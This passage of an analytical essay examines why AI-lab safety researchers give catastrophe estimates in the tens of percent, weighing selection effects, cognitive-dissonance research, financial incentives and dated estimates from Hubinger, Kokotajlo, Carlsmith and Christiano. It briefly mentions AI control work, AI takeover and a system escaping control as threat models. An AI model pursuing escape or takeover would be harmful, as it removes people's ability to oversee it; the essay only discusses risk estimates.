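| 5% | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
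| 10% | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 15 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 40% | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **31.55** |

The labs end up with about 32 of the 100 researchers. Of those, 76 percent (24 / 31.55) give an estimate between 10 and 40 percent, compared with 45 percent of the original group. The difference comes only from which researchers the labs ended up with, but a visitor might conclude that working closely with AI had led them to agree.

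The middle of the group changes much less. The median rises from 15 to 20 percent, and the mean falls from 28 to 25 percent. Selection in this example mainly removes the tails, because it is about equally strong at both ends.

A lopsided filter would also shift the center. The last two rows below keep the same chances for the middle of the group but set the chance at one end to 0.5, so that only people at the other end tend to stay away.

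| Who tends to stay away | Number at the labs | Share at 10–40% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all 100 researchers) | 100 | 45% | 15% | 28% |
| Both ends | 32 | 76% | 20% | 25% |
| Only people at 70 and 95% | 44 | 54% | 10% | 18% |
| Only people at 1 and 5% | 39 | 62% | 20% | 36% |

The mean is twice as high when only the unworried stay away as when only the very worried do, although the 100 researchers hold the same views in both cases. Correcting the labs' average for selection therefore requires knowing whether the unworried or the very worried are more likely to stay away.

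These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, selection can only keep estimates that people already hold. Forty-five of the researchers put the risk between 10 and 40 percent before any lab hired them. Something else must explain those estimates, such as the evidence or people's habits in estimating unknown risks.

Selection also continues after hiring. Suppose that each year the labs lose 10 percent of the researchers who put the risk at 20 percent, and 25 percent of those who put it at 70 percent. After five years, 59 percent of the first group would remain, but only 24 percent of the second. Pay works against this selection. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes "golden handcuffs", high pay that leads some people to stay longer than they think they should, presumably including some who are alarmed about the risk.

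### Whether a high estimate is a reason to stay away

Expecting disaster isn't clearly a reason to avoid the labs. A researcher who wants to reduce the risk should take a lab job if that would leave the risk lower than her next best option would. Whether it would depends on what her work changes, which she can't infer from her estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 80 percent. She thinks her safety work at a lab would lower it by 0.003 percentage points, helping the lab move faster would raise it by 0.001, and the job she'd give up would lower it by 0.001. Joining would therefore leave the risk 0.001 points lower than keeping that job, which amounts to an expected 80,000 lives saved out of eight billion. Another researcher, who puts the risk at 15 percent, might think her safety work would lower it by 0.001 points and her contribution to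 speed would raise it by 0.002. She should stay out because joining would raise the risk, even though she is far less worried than the first researcher.

The level of the risk can still affect how much a job matters. Suppose a piece of safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same small fraction, whatever those odds are. The probability then falls by an amount roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the researcher's estimate. This product is 0.16 at both 20 and 80 percent, so researchers with those estimates should expect about the same benefit from the work. It is about 0.05 at 95 percent and 0.01 at 1 percent, so a researcher at 95 percent should expect almost five times as much benefit as one at 1 percent. If the work raises the odds instead, the same formula gives the size of the harm, so on this model changing the estimate alone never turns a helpful job into a harmful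 one.

In practice, though, people often give a high estimate for the same reason they distrust lab safety work. A researcher who puts the risk at 95 percent usually thinks that current alignment methods will fail on superintelligence. If she is right, improving those methods achieves little, and anything that brings superintelligence closer does harm. A researcher who puts the risk at 80 percent because she thinks the methods could work but the companies are careless has a much better reason to join a lab.

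Some people also refuse on moral grounds to take part in a project that may kill everyone, even if their own part in it would help. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent can hold that principle, but will find it easier to set aside than someone who puts the risk at 90 percent.

### The arguments about joining

Joe Rogero, who works at MIRI, says his answer is "always 'No'" when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab (*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, 2025). He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, that none of them is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment, and that most of their safety work enables or excuses further scaling.

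His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward those they prefer. This technique made models do more of what people wanted and also helped turn them into chatbots that companies could sell. 80,000 Hours uses the same example but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces the risk on balance. It advises against jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress toward transformative AI, but considers some lab safety jobs among the most valuable anywhere.

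The best argument for joining a lab's safety team is access. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to start on one, points out that lab staff can study unreleased models with far more computing power than outsiders have. Lab staff also have a manager whose job includes arguing for changes to the system based on their findings, while an outside researcher has to hope that somebody at the lab reads the paper, believes it and makes the change.

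However, useful safety research doesn't always require such access. According to the same essay, most promising safety agendas began outside the labs. Its latest example is AI control, which aims to get safe work out of models that may be misaligned. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered it before the labs took it up.

80,000 Hours thinks people have a weak argument when they say that turning down a lab job changes nothing because the lab will hire someone else. A job offer is evidence that the lab expects the applicant to do the work better than the next candidate, so joining adds to whatever good or harm the work does. Being replaceable is therefore not much of an excuse for someone who has already decided that the work is harmful.

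Rogero doubts that worried employees can steer the company or raise the alarm, as some hope. He argues that new employees won't see the most sensitive information, that a whistleblower can usually act only once, and that there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. In spring 2024, several safety-focused employees left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leadership, which suggests that even senior people had limited influence. A few worried researchers can't count on wide support among the staff, though employees can have a lot of power when most of them want the same thing. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive largely because the staff backed him when the board removed him in 2023.

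The dispute persists because much of it concerns effects that nobody measures. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt argued that researchers who can't keep up with scaling may end up in a nearly ceremonial role. Derek Shiller replied under the essay in February 2024 that this was far from obvious. He also thought that capability researchers would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. Both effects seem plausible, and a researcher has to guess which would be larger on the team she would join.

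### Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate appeared earlier, has given the fullest public account of making this choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining the company to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He also wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future.

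He accepts much of the case against the labs. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try right now. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else may do it anyway.

He joined because he thinks his work could help. He had spent years writing about what AI systems should value and how they might go wrong, and he wanted to learn how a lab makes these decisions. He also considers Anthropic good for the world on balance, since it can publish safety research, set an example for other companies and support regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't treat that judgment as decisive, because he knows people doing safety work at organizations he trusts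 less and thinks they are right to be there.

Carlsmith also considers the objections. One is that a model's written instructions hardly matter if the real danger comes from models that ignore them. He gives this some weight, but thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions. Another is that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and leave other organizations short of people. He agrees that this is a real drawback and says he is mostly accepting it. He also expects his colleagues and his pay to put pressure on his views, and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company.

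Carlsmith and Rogero both believe that the labs are taking an unacceptable risk without an adequate plan. They disagree about what one more safety researcher would change, and each decided whether to work at a lab on that basis. So knowing that someone is alarmed doesn't tell you whether they will work at one.

Still, "double-digit" starts at 10 percent, so Carlsmith's case is weak evidence of what people do when their estimate is 80 percent. Kokotajlo's is better evidence, because he gave his 70 percent estimate while he worked at OpenAI. Clearly, some people with high estimates do work at the labs. Someone at MIRI, the most pessimistic group in Bensinger's survey, tells every engineer to stay away from them, which suggests that high estimates also keep some people out. Neither case shows how many people are in each group.

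### How the unconvinced drop out

Selection against people with low risk estimates starts long before anyone applies for a job. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes and extends a short essay by the economist Philip Trammell that describes how this happens. People who hear an unusual claim decide whether to look into it, and they usually stop if the opening arguments don't convince them. Those who are convinced stay to hear replies to their remaining objections. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim.

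Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, each step convinces 80 percent of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. Then 800 people hear the second step, 640 the third, 512 the fourth and 410 the fifth, and 328 accept the whole argument. That is 80 percent of the people who heard all five steps. If all 1,000 had heard every step and judged each one the same way, only 33 percent would have accepted the whole argument.

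The believers can also feel unusually secure, because whichever step a skeptic rejected, 80 percent of the people who considered that step accept it. Yet two-thirds of the original audience would have rejected at least one step.

All of this could hold even if the claim is true. Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, said that reading the critics over about four years had made him more worried about AI because so many of them seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but thought arguments can provide only limited evidence either way because the selection effect is so hard to remove. Trammell's model supports Noosphere89's more cautious view when people who left early wrote most of the replies, since their objections will be poor partly because they stopped reading.

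Selection also affects which arguments get developed. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, pointed out that a small and clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. People who think the danger is absurd work on something else. Their quick explanations of why will probably be weak, but their case might have become much stronger if they had worked on it for as long.

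This can lead people to an estimate in the tens of percent even if they correctly weigh everything they know. Suppose there are ten good arguments for expecting catastrophe and ten against, and each would multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Someone who starts at 5 percent and hears all twenty should stay at 5 percent. If the community has found eight of the arguments for and three of those against, that person's odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and their estimate becomes 29 percent. They could correct for this by assuming more counterarguments exist than they have heard, but they would have to guess how many.

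This kind of selection doesn't show that a view is wrong either. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared people who argue that AI risk is high to Christian apologists, who have an answer ready for every common objection, but one member pointed out that defenders of evolution once had much the same advantage over creationists. The imbalance is probably smaller now than in 2023, since critics such as Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor have argued the other side at length. Sempere thought that an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070 was much too high, but his own estimate of around 10 percent wasn't far from those of researchers at the labs.

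The same process can lower the estimates of the groups people compare with safety researchers. A professional forecaster who concludes that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone may well leave election forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters then look more skeptical and the safety field more alarmed, even though she formed her view before joining the field.

High pay weakens this selection effect because it also gives people with low risk estimates a reason to take these jobs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, and a reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought the main reason to work at a frontier lab was that it offers more money and status than other jobs. Plenty of people would work on safety on those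 terms while privately thinking the risk is 1 percent. They might also find the research interesting, or care about more ordinary failures, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice.

### Whom the labs hire

Many more people want to join the labs' safety teams than the labs have places for, so the labs do much of the choosing. They can end up selecting on catastrophe estimates without asking anyone for one. An early version of 80,000 Hours' career guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said a good candidate should have an excellent understanding of the risks from future AI and, for some roles, be comfortable making many quick and morally ambiguous decisions. People who have always dismissed the risks are unlikely to meet the first requirement, and people who consider the whole enterprise monstrous are unlikely to meet the second.

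Research interests probably matter more. Lab safety teams mostly run experiments on current models, and new employees usually join projects the team has already chosen. Researchers who want to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents before anyone builds superintelligence have tended to work elsewhere, including at MIRI. They often prefer theory because they doubt that experiments on today's models reveal much about far smarter ones, and this doubt is also one of the main reasons for very high estimates of the risk. A manager who only wants someone enthusiastic about experiments will therefore turn away some of the most pessimistic applicants, even if they never discuss the risk of catastrophe.

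Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median person there, among both the leadership and the staff as a whole. Most employees of a frontier lab don't work on safety, and if he is right, the safety researchers who give interviews are more alarmed than most people at the companies they seem to represent.

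### Who speaks in public

Only a few of the people a lab hires give a number in public. A researcher who puts the risk at 2 percent has little reason to bring it up, and a journalist has little reason to print it. An estimate of 90 percent is newsworthy, but a researcher who holds it may find it awkward to explain why she still works at the lab.

Suppose that, of the 32 researchers in the worked example, 30 percent of those whose estimates are between 10 and 40 percent make them public, compared with 10 percent of the rest. About eight researchers would then give public estimates, and the expected share of them in the range would be 91 percent, compared with 76 percent of all the researchers at the labs and 45 percent of the original group.

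The companies' own rules can add to this. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms that let him write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, except that he needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He still expected informal pressure. At OpenAI, until May 2024, departing employees had a financial incentive to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Rules like that mostly silence harsh critics, who are more likely than most to have high estimates.

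The published estimates don't fit the example neatly, however. Aaronson's 2 percent and Kokotajlo's 70 percent are both public, and few of the other published figures fall clearly within the range. If there is a filter on who speaks publicly, it is either weaker than the one in the example or partly hidden by people who say "over 10 percent" without giving an upper limit.

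## The case that the range reflects dissonance and self-interest

A researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and who helps a company build it, is in an uncomfortable position. She could resolve the conflict by quitting, or by coming to believe that the risk is 20 percent instead of 70, so that the job feels defensible again. If many lab researchers have lowered their estimates this way, those estimates are in the tens of percent partly because higher ones are painful to hold while working at a lab.

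Dissonance differs from a selection effect because people have to change their minds, and from lying because the researcher would sincerely believe the lower estimate.

Jacob Coxon came close to this accusation when he resigned from Anthropic. According to TechSpot (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic did understand the stakes but had found another justification for carrying on. Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith expected some of this pressure on his own views.

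The theory also has to explain why people would stop at 20 percent instead of going down to 1. *Wishful Thinking* suggests an answer with an economic model in which people lean toward beliefs that make them feel better, but find a belief harder to hold the more unlikely it makes the truth look. A lab researcher who regularly sees models misbehave would struggle to believe the risk was only 0.1 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that wishful thinking divides the odds a researcher gives to catastrophe by four.

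| Estimate without wishful thinking | Estimate with it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 10% | 3% |

In this example, researchers end up between 10 and 50 percent only if they would otherwise have said between 31 and 80. So if dissonance explains the range, the evidence looks considerably worse to lab researchers than their estimates indicate. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary can't easily use this explanation, because dissonance lowers estimates and the critic needs to explain why they are so high.

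### The one-dollar experiment

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He and James Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith at Anthropic) published its most famous test, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, in 1959. They had Stanford students spend an hour on two dull tasks, filling and emptying a tray of spools and then turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. That participant was actually working for the experimenters.

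An interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Control, who didn't have to tell anyone the tasks were fun | −0.45 |
| Offered $1 | +1.35 |
| Offered $20 | −0.05 |

The students who got $20 had an obvious reason for saying something they didn't believe, while those who got $1 had a much weaker one. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the $1 group had reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

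Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, describes a similar pattern among children whom experimenters told not to play with an attractive toy. Weeks later, after the experimenters withdrew the threat of punishment, children who had faced a severe threat were more likely to play with the toy than those who had faced a mild one. The mild threat didn't fully explain why the second group had obeyed, so those children seem to have persuaded themselves that the toy wasn't worth having.

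These results are awkward for critics of the labs, because a job offer of $550,000 looks more like the $20 than the $1, so high pay should leave researchers less need to change their beliefs. A researcher could admit to herself that the work is dangerous and that she does it for the money. But that wouldn't comfort someone who took the job to protect humanity, because she wouldn't consider money a good enough reason.

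The experiment was also small, and the analysis left out 11 of the 71 students. Six of the 11, including four in the $1 group, had refused the money, told the other participant the truth or tried to arrange to explain things to her later. People who refuse to say something they don't believe are probably less likely to come to believe it, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect.

### What a much larger replication found

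*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 39 labs in 19 countries and 4,898 recruits. The labs used a later version of the experiment, which varies people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. At most of the labs, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other university policies.

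Afterward, all three groups rated their support for higher fees, an unpopular policy, from 1 to 9. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who freely chose to argue for higher fees would change their minds the most, because they couldn't say the experimenter had made them do it.

| Group | Average support |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, with a reminder that they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for it, with no reminder | 2.66 |
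| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

Free choice made no detectable difference. The gap between the first two groups was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the 95 percent confidence interval ruled out all but a tiny effect. Writing the arguments did have an effect, since the first group ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favorable than the third.

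Discomfort doesn't seem to have caused that change. Students who argued against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. But within the free-choice group, those who felt worst supported the policy less. A simpler explanation, which Vaidis and colleagues consider plausible, is that the students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

The same could happen at a lab without anyone feeling guilty. A researcher who spends years explaining to recruits and reporters why her company's safety plan might work could gradually come to believe it. But safety researchers also spend much of their time explaining how models could become dangerous, which should push their estimates of the risk up.

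The effect in the experiment was modest, at 0.26 standard deviations. If researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of that size is 6.5 points, far too little to lower an estimate from 70 percent to 20. But the students wrote for five minutes at most, and a career might have a larger effect.

Several of the same researchers replied to their critics in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). One objection was that the students who got no reminder still felt fairly free to refuse, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. The researchers replied that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and those studies had still reported the effect. They agreed that their result doesn't disprove dissonance theory, but it casts doubt on one of the most popular ways of demonstrating it, so critics of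 the labs can't treat the mechanism as settled psychology.

### Workers who stop believing in the danger

In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a version of the theory that relies less on guilt. It models workers in hazardous industries. As FEE, a free-market educational foundation, summarizes it, high wages attract workers to a dangerous job, they come to believe the job is safe, and then they don't buy safety equipment. In the model, a worker adopts the comforting belief if the comfort outweighs the harm from the mistakes the belief will lead to.

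Suppose fear of an accident costs a builder the equivalent of $2,000 a year. A harness costs $500 a year and would prevent $1,500 in expected injuries, but he won't buy one if he thinks the job is safe. The false belief therefore costs him $1,000 and saves him $2,000 worth of fear, so he adopts it. If the harness prevented $4,000 in injuries, the false belief would cost him $3,500, and he would stay afraid and buy the harness.

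People don't do this calculation. Dickens acknowledged that dissonance is unconscious, but argued that unconscious reactions can still take consequences into account.

The model is more worrying for AI than for building sites, because a lab researcher has very little to lose personally by being wrong. Suppose that a falsely low estimate leads her to take a job that raises the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. Her own chance of dying rises by only 1 in 100,000, while she feels better every day. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths, almost all of them other people's. Someone who cared only about herself would have little reason to get the number right. But many safety researchers entered the field because they care about those other people, and they would consider the mistake very serious.

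There is some field evidence from the pandemic that people become more optimistic about dangers they are about to face. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, studied people working from home whose employers had set a date for their return. The closer the date, the more optimistic they were about the extra infection risk at work. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that the survey covered more than 3,800 people, and that those about to go back were also more pessimistic about the risks of staying at home. According to an abstract by Cohn, the differences were larger among people more likely to become severely ill.

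This is better evidence than a comparison between people who chose dangerous jobs and people who didn't, because employers set the dates. But these workers hadn't chosen to put anyone in danger, so they were probably relieving fear rather than guilt. Guilt about AI should mostly affect the people who build it, while anyone who expects AI to kill them has a reason to be afraid. So the similar estimates inside and outside the labs are evidence against a large effect of guilt, but they don't rule out that fear lowers everyone's estimates.

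Other field evidence suggests that workers know when their jobs are dangerous. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reports in *Job Safety* that in a sample of 496 workers, 24 percent of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, compared with all of those in the riskiest. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) describe a similar correlation between perceived and actual risk. Such a correlation could exist even if workers underestimated every risk, but Viscusi reports in an article for the Cato Institute that chemical workers' accident estimates matched the published rate.

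Accidents at chemical plants happen often enough to remind complacent workers of the danger. Nobody will learn about the risk of extinction that way, so wishful thinking about it is more likely to go uncorrected.

Workers who do underestimate a danger may simply have got used to it. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey of 915 workers on Norwegian oil platforms, who associated risk more with disasters and major accidents than with their routine tasks. Studies of construction workers and of railway staff who couple train cars found that both groups underestimated the risks of familiar jobs. A researcher who talks to a helpful model all day may also stop feeling that it is dangerous, without any dissonance to resolve. But extinction is closer to a major accident than to a routine task, so the same habits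 of mind could lead her to overestimate its risk.

### Money, status and friends

Financial interest can bias a researcher even if she feels no discomfort, because her estimate of the risk may affect whether she thinks she has to leave. Suppose she would feel obliged to quit if she thought the risk was above 50 percent, and quitting would cost her $3 million in pay and stock. She then has a strong financial reason to look for flaws in any argument for 60 percent. She has much less reason to scrutinize an argument for 30 percent, since she could accept it and keep her job.

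Staff at these companies can have a lot of money at stake. According to Fortune, employees and other investors together own about 47 percent of OpenAI. Individual safety researchers' holdings are usually private, so outsiders can't check whether those with more stock give lower estimates.

Estimates of the space shuttle's risk differed along these lines. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If interests had the same effect at AI companies, executives and senior staff would be much less worried than the researchers under them.

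There is little sign that people with the most at stake financially lower their estimates the most. Amodei's 25 percent isn't obviously lower than Hubinger's "over 10 percent", although Amodei's estimate covers a broader event. TechSpot also reports Coxon's impression that senior employees were more concerned than others. That doesn't fit the idea either, though it is one former employee's account, and people may become senior in a safety-focused company partly because they take the risk seriously.

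Status and friendship may matter more than money for people who could earn a good living elsewhere. A researcher whose closest friends work at the same lab can't easily conclude that the lab's work is indefensible without thinking less of them. If she can't persuade them to stop, she can do little to reduce the danger, and taking it seriously brings her a lot of dread. Each person who decides not to think about the risk makes it a little harder for the others to act on it, which gives them a reason to stop thinking about it too.

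Many safety researchers enjoy machine learning, and a long pause in AI development would end much of the work they like best. So they have a motive to believe that the best way to make AI safe is to keep experimenting on new models. They can believe this and still put the risk of catastrophe in the tens of percent.

### "Someone worse would build it anyway"

A researcher can relieve the conflict without changing her estimate. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they think they have to build the technology themselves despite the risk. Someone who believes this can put the risk at 40 percent and feel that her work is necessary because the risk is so high.

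The justification may be correct. If other companies would build superintelligence just as soon and less carefully, a more careful company could reduce the risk by building it first. Carlsmith considers this kind of argument the labs' only viable defense.

But the argument depends on estimates that hardly anyone publishes. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if a careful lab stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of building superintelligence first, and the risk in that case is only 25 percent. If its rivals behave exactly as they would have anyway, the overall risk falls to about 36 percent:

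0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 40% = 36.25%

Now suppose that the extra competition makes the rivals hurry, which raises the risk from 40 to 48 percent if one of them wins:

0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 48% = 42.25%

The lab has now made things worse. The break-even point is 45 percent, so the lab should exist only if it adds less than five percentage points to its rivals' risk. Nobody knows how much it adds with nearly enough precision to tell, and a researcher who wants to keep her job has a strong incentive to guess low.

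A high public estimate doesn't show that a lab researcher has avoided motivated reasoning. She could engage in it and still honestly tell a journalist that she puts the risk at around 40 percent. Critics would do better to ask lab researchers how much their company speeds up its competitors, and what evidence would convince them that it should stop.

### Interests that pull both ways

Safety researchers also gain when the risk seems large, because their work gets more attention and their teams have a stronger claim to staff and computing power. If everyone agreed that the risk was 0.01 percent, companies would need far fewer of them. Many could move to other well-paid work in machine learning, so job security is probably a weaker motive than status or the wish to have spent their careers on something important.

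Together, these interests could favor the middle of the scale. A researcher may want the risk to be high enough that her work matters, but low enough that the work might succeed and that helping a lab doesn't feel monstrous. This is the best version of the self-interest explanation because it accounts for why estimates aren't near either end. It also fits the similar figures that safety researchers outside the labs give, since they want their work to matter too.

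However, an explanation like this is easy to invent for any number. Critics could have accused Hubinger of protecting his employer if he had said 1 percent, or of exaggerating the importance of his own job if he had said 60. A theory that predicts all of these answers equally well gets no support from any of them. Dissonance theory has the same problem when its defenders allow too many ways of relieving discomfort. Sleegers and colleagues give the examples of people blaming the feeling on something else or deciding that the issue is trivial, either of which could explain away an experiment in which nobody changed their mind.

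### Predictions that could fail

The theory can be tested only if its proponents say in advance whose estimates should move, in which direction and when. Guilt and financial interest would affect estimates differently, and researchers' positions may not affect their estimates at all.

| Comparison | If guilt lowers estimates | If financial interest lowers estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The same person before and after deciding to join | Falls once she commits herself | Falls once she has pay or stock to lose |
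| Well-paid and poorly paid staff in similar jobs | Falls more among the poorly paid | Falls more among the well paid |
| Capability and safety staff with equal pay and stock | Falls more among capability staff | Falls about equally |
| Someone who sells all her stock but stays in the job | No change | Rises |

Researchers who accept the "someone worse" justification have less need to lower their risk estimates, so among people doing the same job, estimates should fall more for those who reject it. If every rival credibly agreed to stop, researchers who had relied on this justification would have to quit, find another reason to continue or start believing that the work was safer. A real agreement would also reduce the risk, so a test would have to use a risk the agreement didn't change, such as the chance that a particular system would escape control if the company built it.

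These predictions all concern what people privately believe, so a researcher who only softens what she says in public wouldn't confirm any of them. Testing them would require many confidential answers. A comparison of two groups would need about 230 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the tuition essays, while Bensinger's survey had about nine people from OpenAI. Surveying the same people before they apply for a lab job and again a year later would probably require far fewer, especially if the survey also followed applicants who didn't get the job.

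## Whether estimates move with the evidence or with the employer

Nobody has run a survey like that, but a few people have given estimates both before and after changing jobs. If estimates follow the evidence, they should change after informative events but not when someone changes employer. If dissonance shapes them, they should fall when a researcher joins a lab and rise when she leaves. If selection produces the range, each person's estimate can stay the same as people join and leave labs.

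The timing of a change in someone's estimate matters as much as its direction. A new employee sees unreleased models and internal test results, so her estimate might move in her first months because of what she has learned from them. Someone who quits in alarm has usually raised her estimate before she leaves.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Job change | Difference in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
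| Hubinger | 80%, around 2022 | Over 10%, 2026 | Joined Anthropic | Earlier event unknown; later one is extinction within ten years |
| Kokotajlo | 65%, 2021 | 70%, 2023 | Joined OpenAI | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070; then undefined "doom" |
| Kokotajlo | 70%, 2023 | 70%, 2024 | Left OpenAI | Undefined "doom"; then AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity |
| Carlsmith | 5%, 2021 | Over 10%, 2022 | None | None |
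| Carlsmith | Over 10%, 2022 | "Double-digit", 2025 | About to join Anthropic | The later figure has no end date |
| Amodei | 10–25%, 2023 | 25%, 2025 | None | Catastrophe for civilization; then things going "really, really badly" |
| Christiano | 4% over one year, September 2026 | "More like" 10% than 1% over one year, November 2026 | Had just joined OpenAI's board | Loss of control; then AI takeover |

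### Hubinger's apparent fall

At first sight, Hubinger is the best example of a researcher lowering his estimate to fit his job. A forum commenter recalled that his estimate was 80 percent around 2022, when he was probably still at MIRI. By September 2026 he was leading a team at Anthropic and put the risk at "over 10 percent".

But the commenter didn't say what the 80 percent referred to. The 2026 figure is only a lower bound on the chance of extinction within ten years. Suppose Hubinger still gives an 80 percent chance to an existential catastrophe at some point, and thinks half of that risk falls in the next ten years and half of those catastrophes would kill everyone. His estimate for extinction within a decade would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 percent, which he could honestly call "over 10". The event in the 2026 figure is clear. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, gives him credit for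 writing "kill all humans" when so many people use "existential risk" to mean different things.

He may also have become more optimistic. But in his 2025 essay he lowered the odds for only the smallest of the three dangers he had listed. A researcher looking for comfort would have gained more by lowering the odds for the largest.

Rohin Shah's apparent rise after he joined DeepMind, from 5 percent to between 33 and 70, was likewise only a change of question.

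### Kokotajlo, Carlsmith and Amodei

Kokotajlo is the clearest case, because he gave estimates before, during and after his time at a lab. He gave 65 percent as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, joined OpenAI in 2022, and said 70 percent while he worked there. He left in the spring of 2024, and that June The New York Times again reported his estimate as 70 percent. The three estimates aren't for exactly the same event, but they show no sign of falling while he was employed and rising after he left, as dissonance would predict. He seems to have had a high estimate before he joined and kept it throughout, which is consistent with selection.

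He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. 80,000 Hours describes its best-known publication, *AI 2027*, as a narrative in which AI takes over by 2030. Publishing this scenario doesn't show that he became more pessimistic after leaving, since someone can describe an outcome without thinking it has become more likely.

Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled between 2021 and May 2022, to over 10 percent, more than three years before he moved to Anthropic. When he announced the move, he still put the probability of disaster in double digits. Cognitive dissonance should start when someone commits to a job, and he had already committed. But both figures are imprecise enough that his estimate could have fallen from 40 percent to 12, and he gave the later one before he started work.

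Amodei's estimates are weak evidence about the effect of changing employers, because he gave both while running Anthropic. His 2025 estimate of 25 percent was the top of his 2023 range. Anthropic became far more valuable between the two answers, so if his financial interest lowered his estimate, something else raised it by about as much.

Geoffrey Irving and Alex Turner both left Google DeepMind and later spoke publicly about the danger. Irving, who had also worked at OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that "the risk is ramping up pretty fast", according to The Jerusalem Post. Turner wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Neither gave a percentage, and Turner was describing what his colleagues believe. Turner's job at DeepMind had involved thinking about that danger, so he knew about it before he left.

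Anna Wang moved in the other direction, from DeepMind to Anthropic. In a post that Zeteo reprinted, she called fears like Coxon's "a common sentiment amongst my peers". That suggests the worry isn't specific to one company's staff, but it doesn't show whether her own view changed when she moved.

### Christiano's figures in the autumn of 2026

Christiano has given more dated figures than anyone else in the table, and several of them came within ten weeks.

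| Date in 2026 | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None |
| Early November | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
| Early November | "Maybe 20 percent" | Misaligned AI stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None |
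| November 16 | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year | None |
| November 16 | "Significantly more than" 10% | AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |

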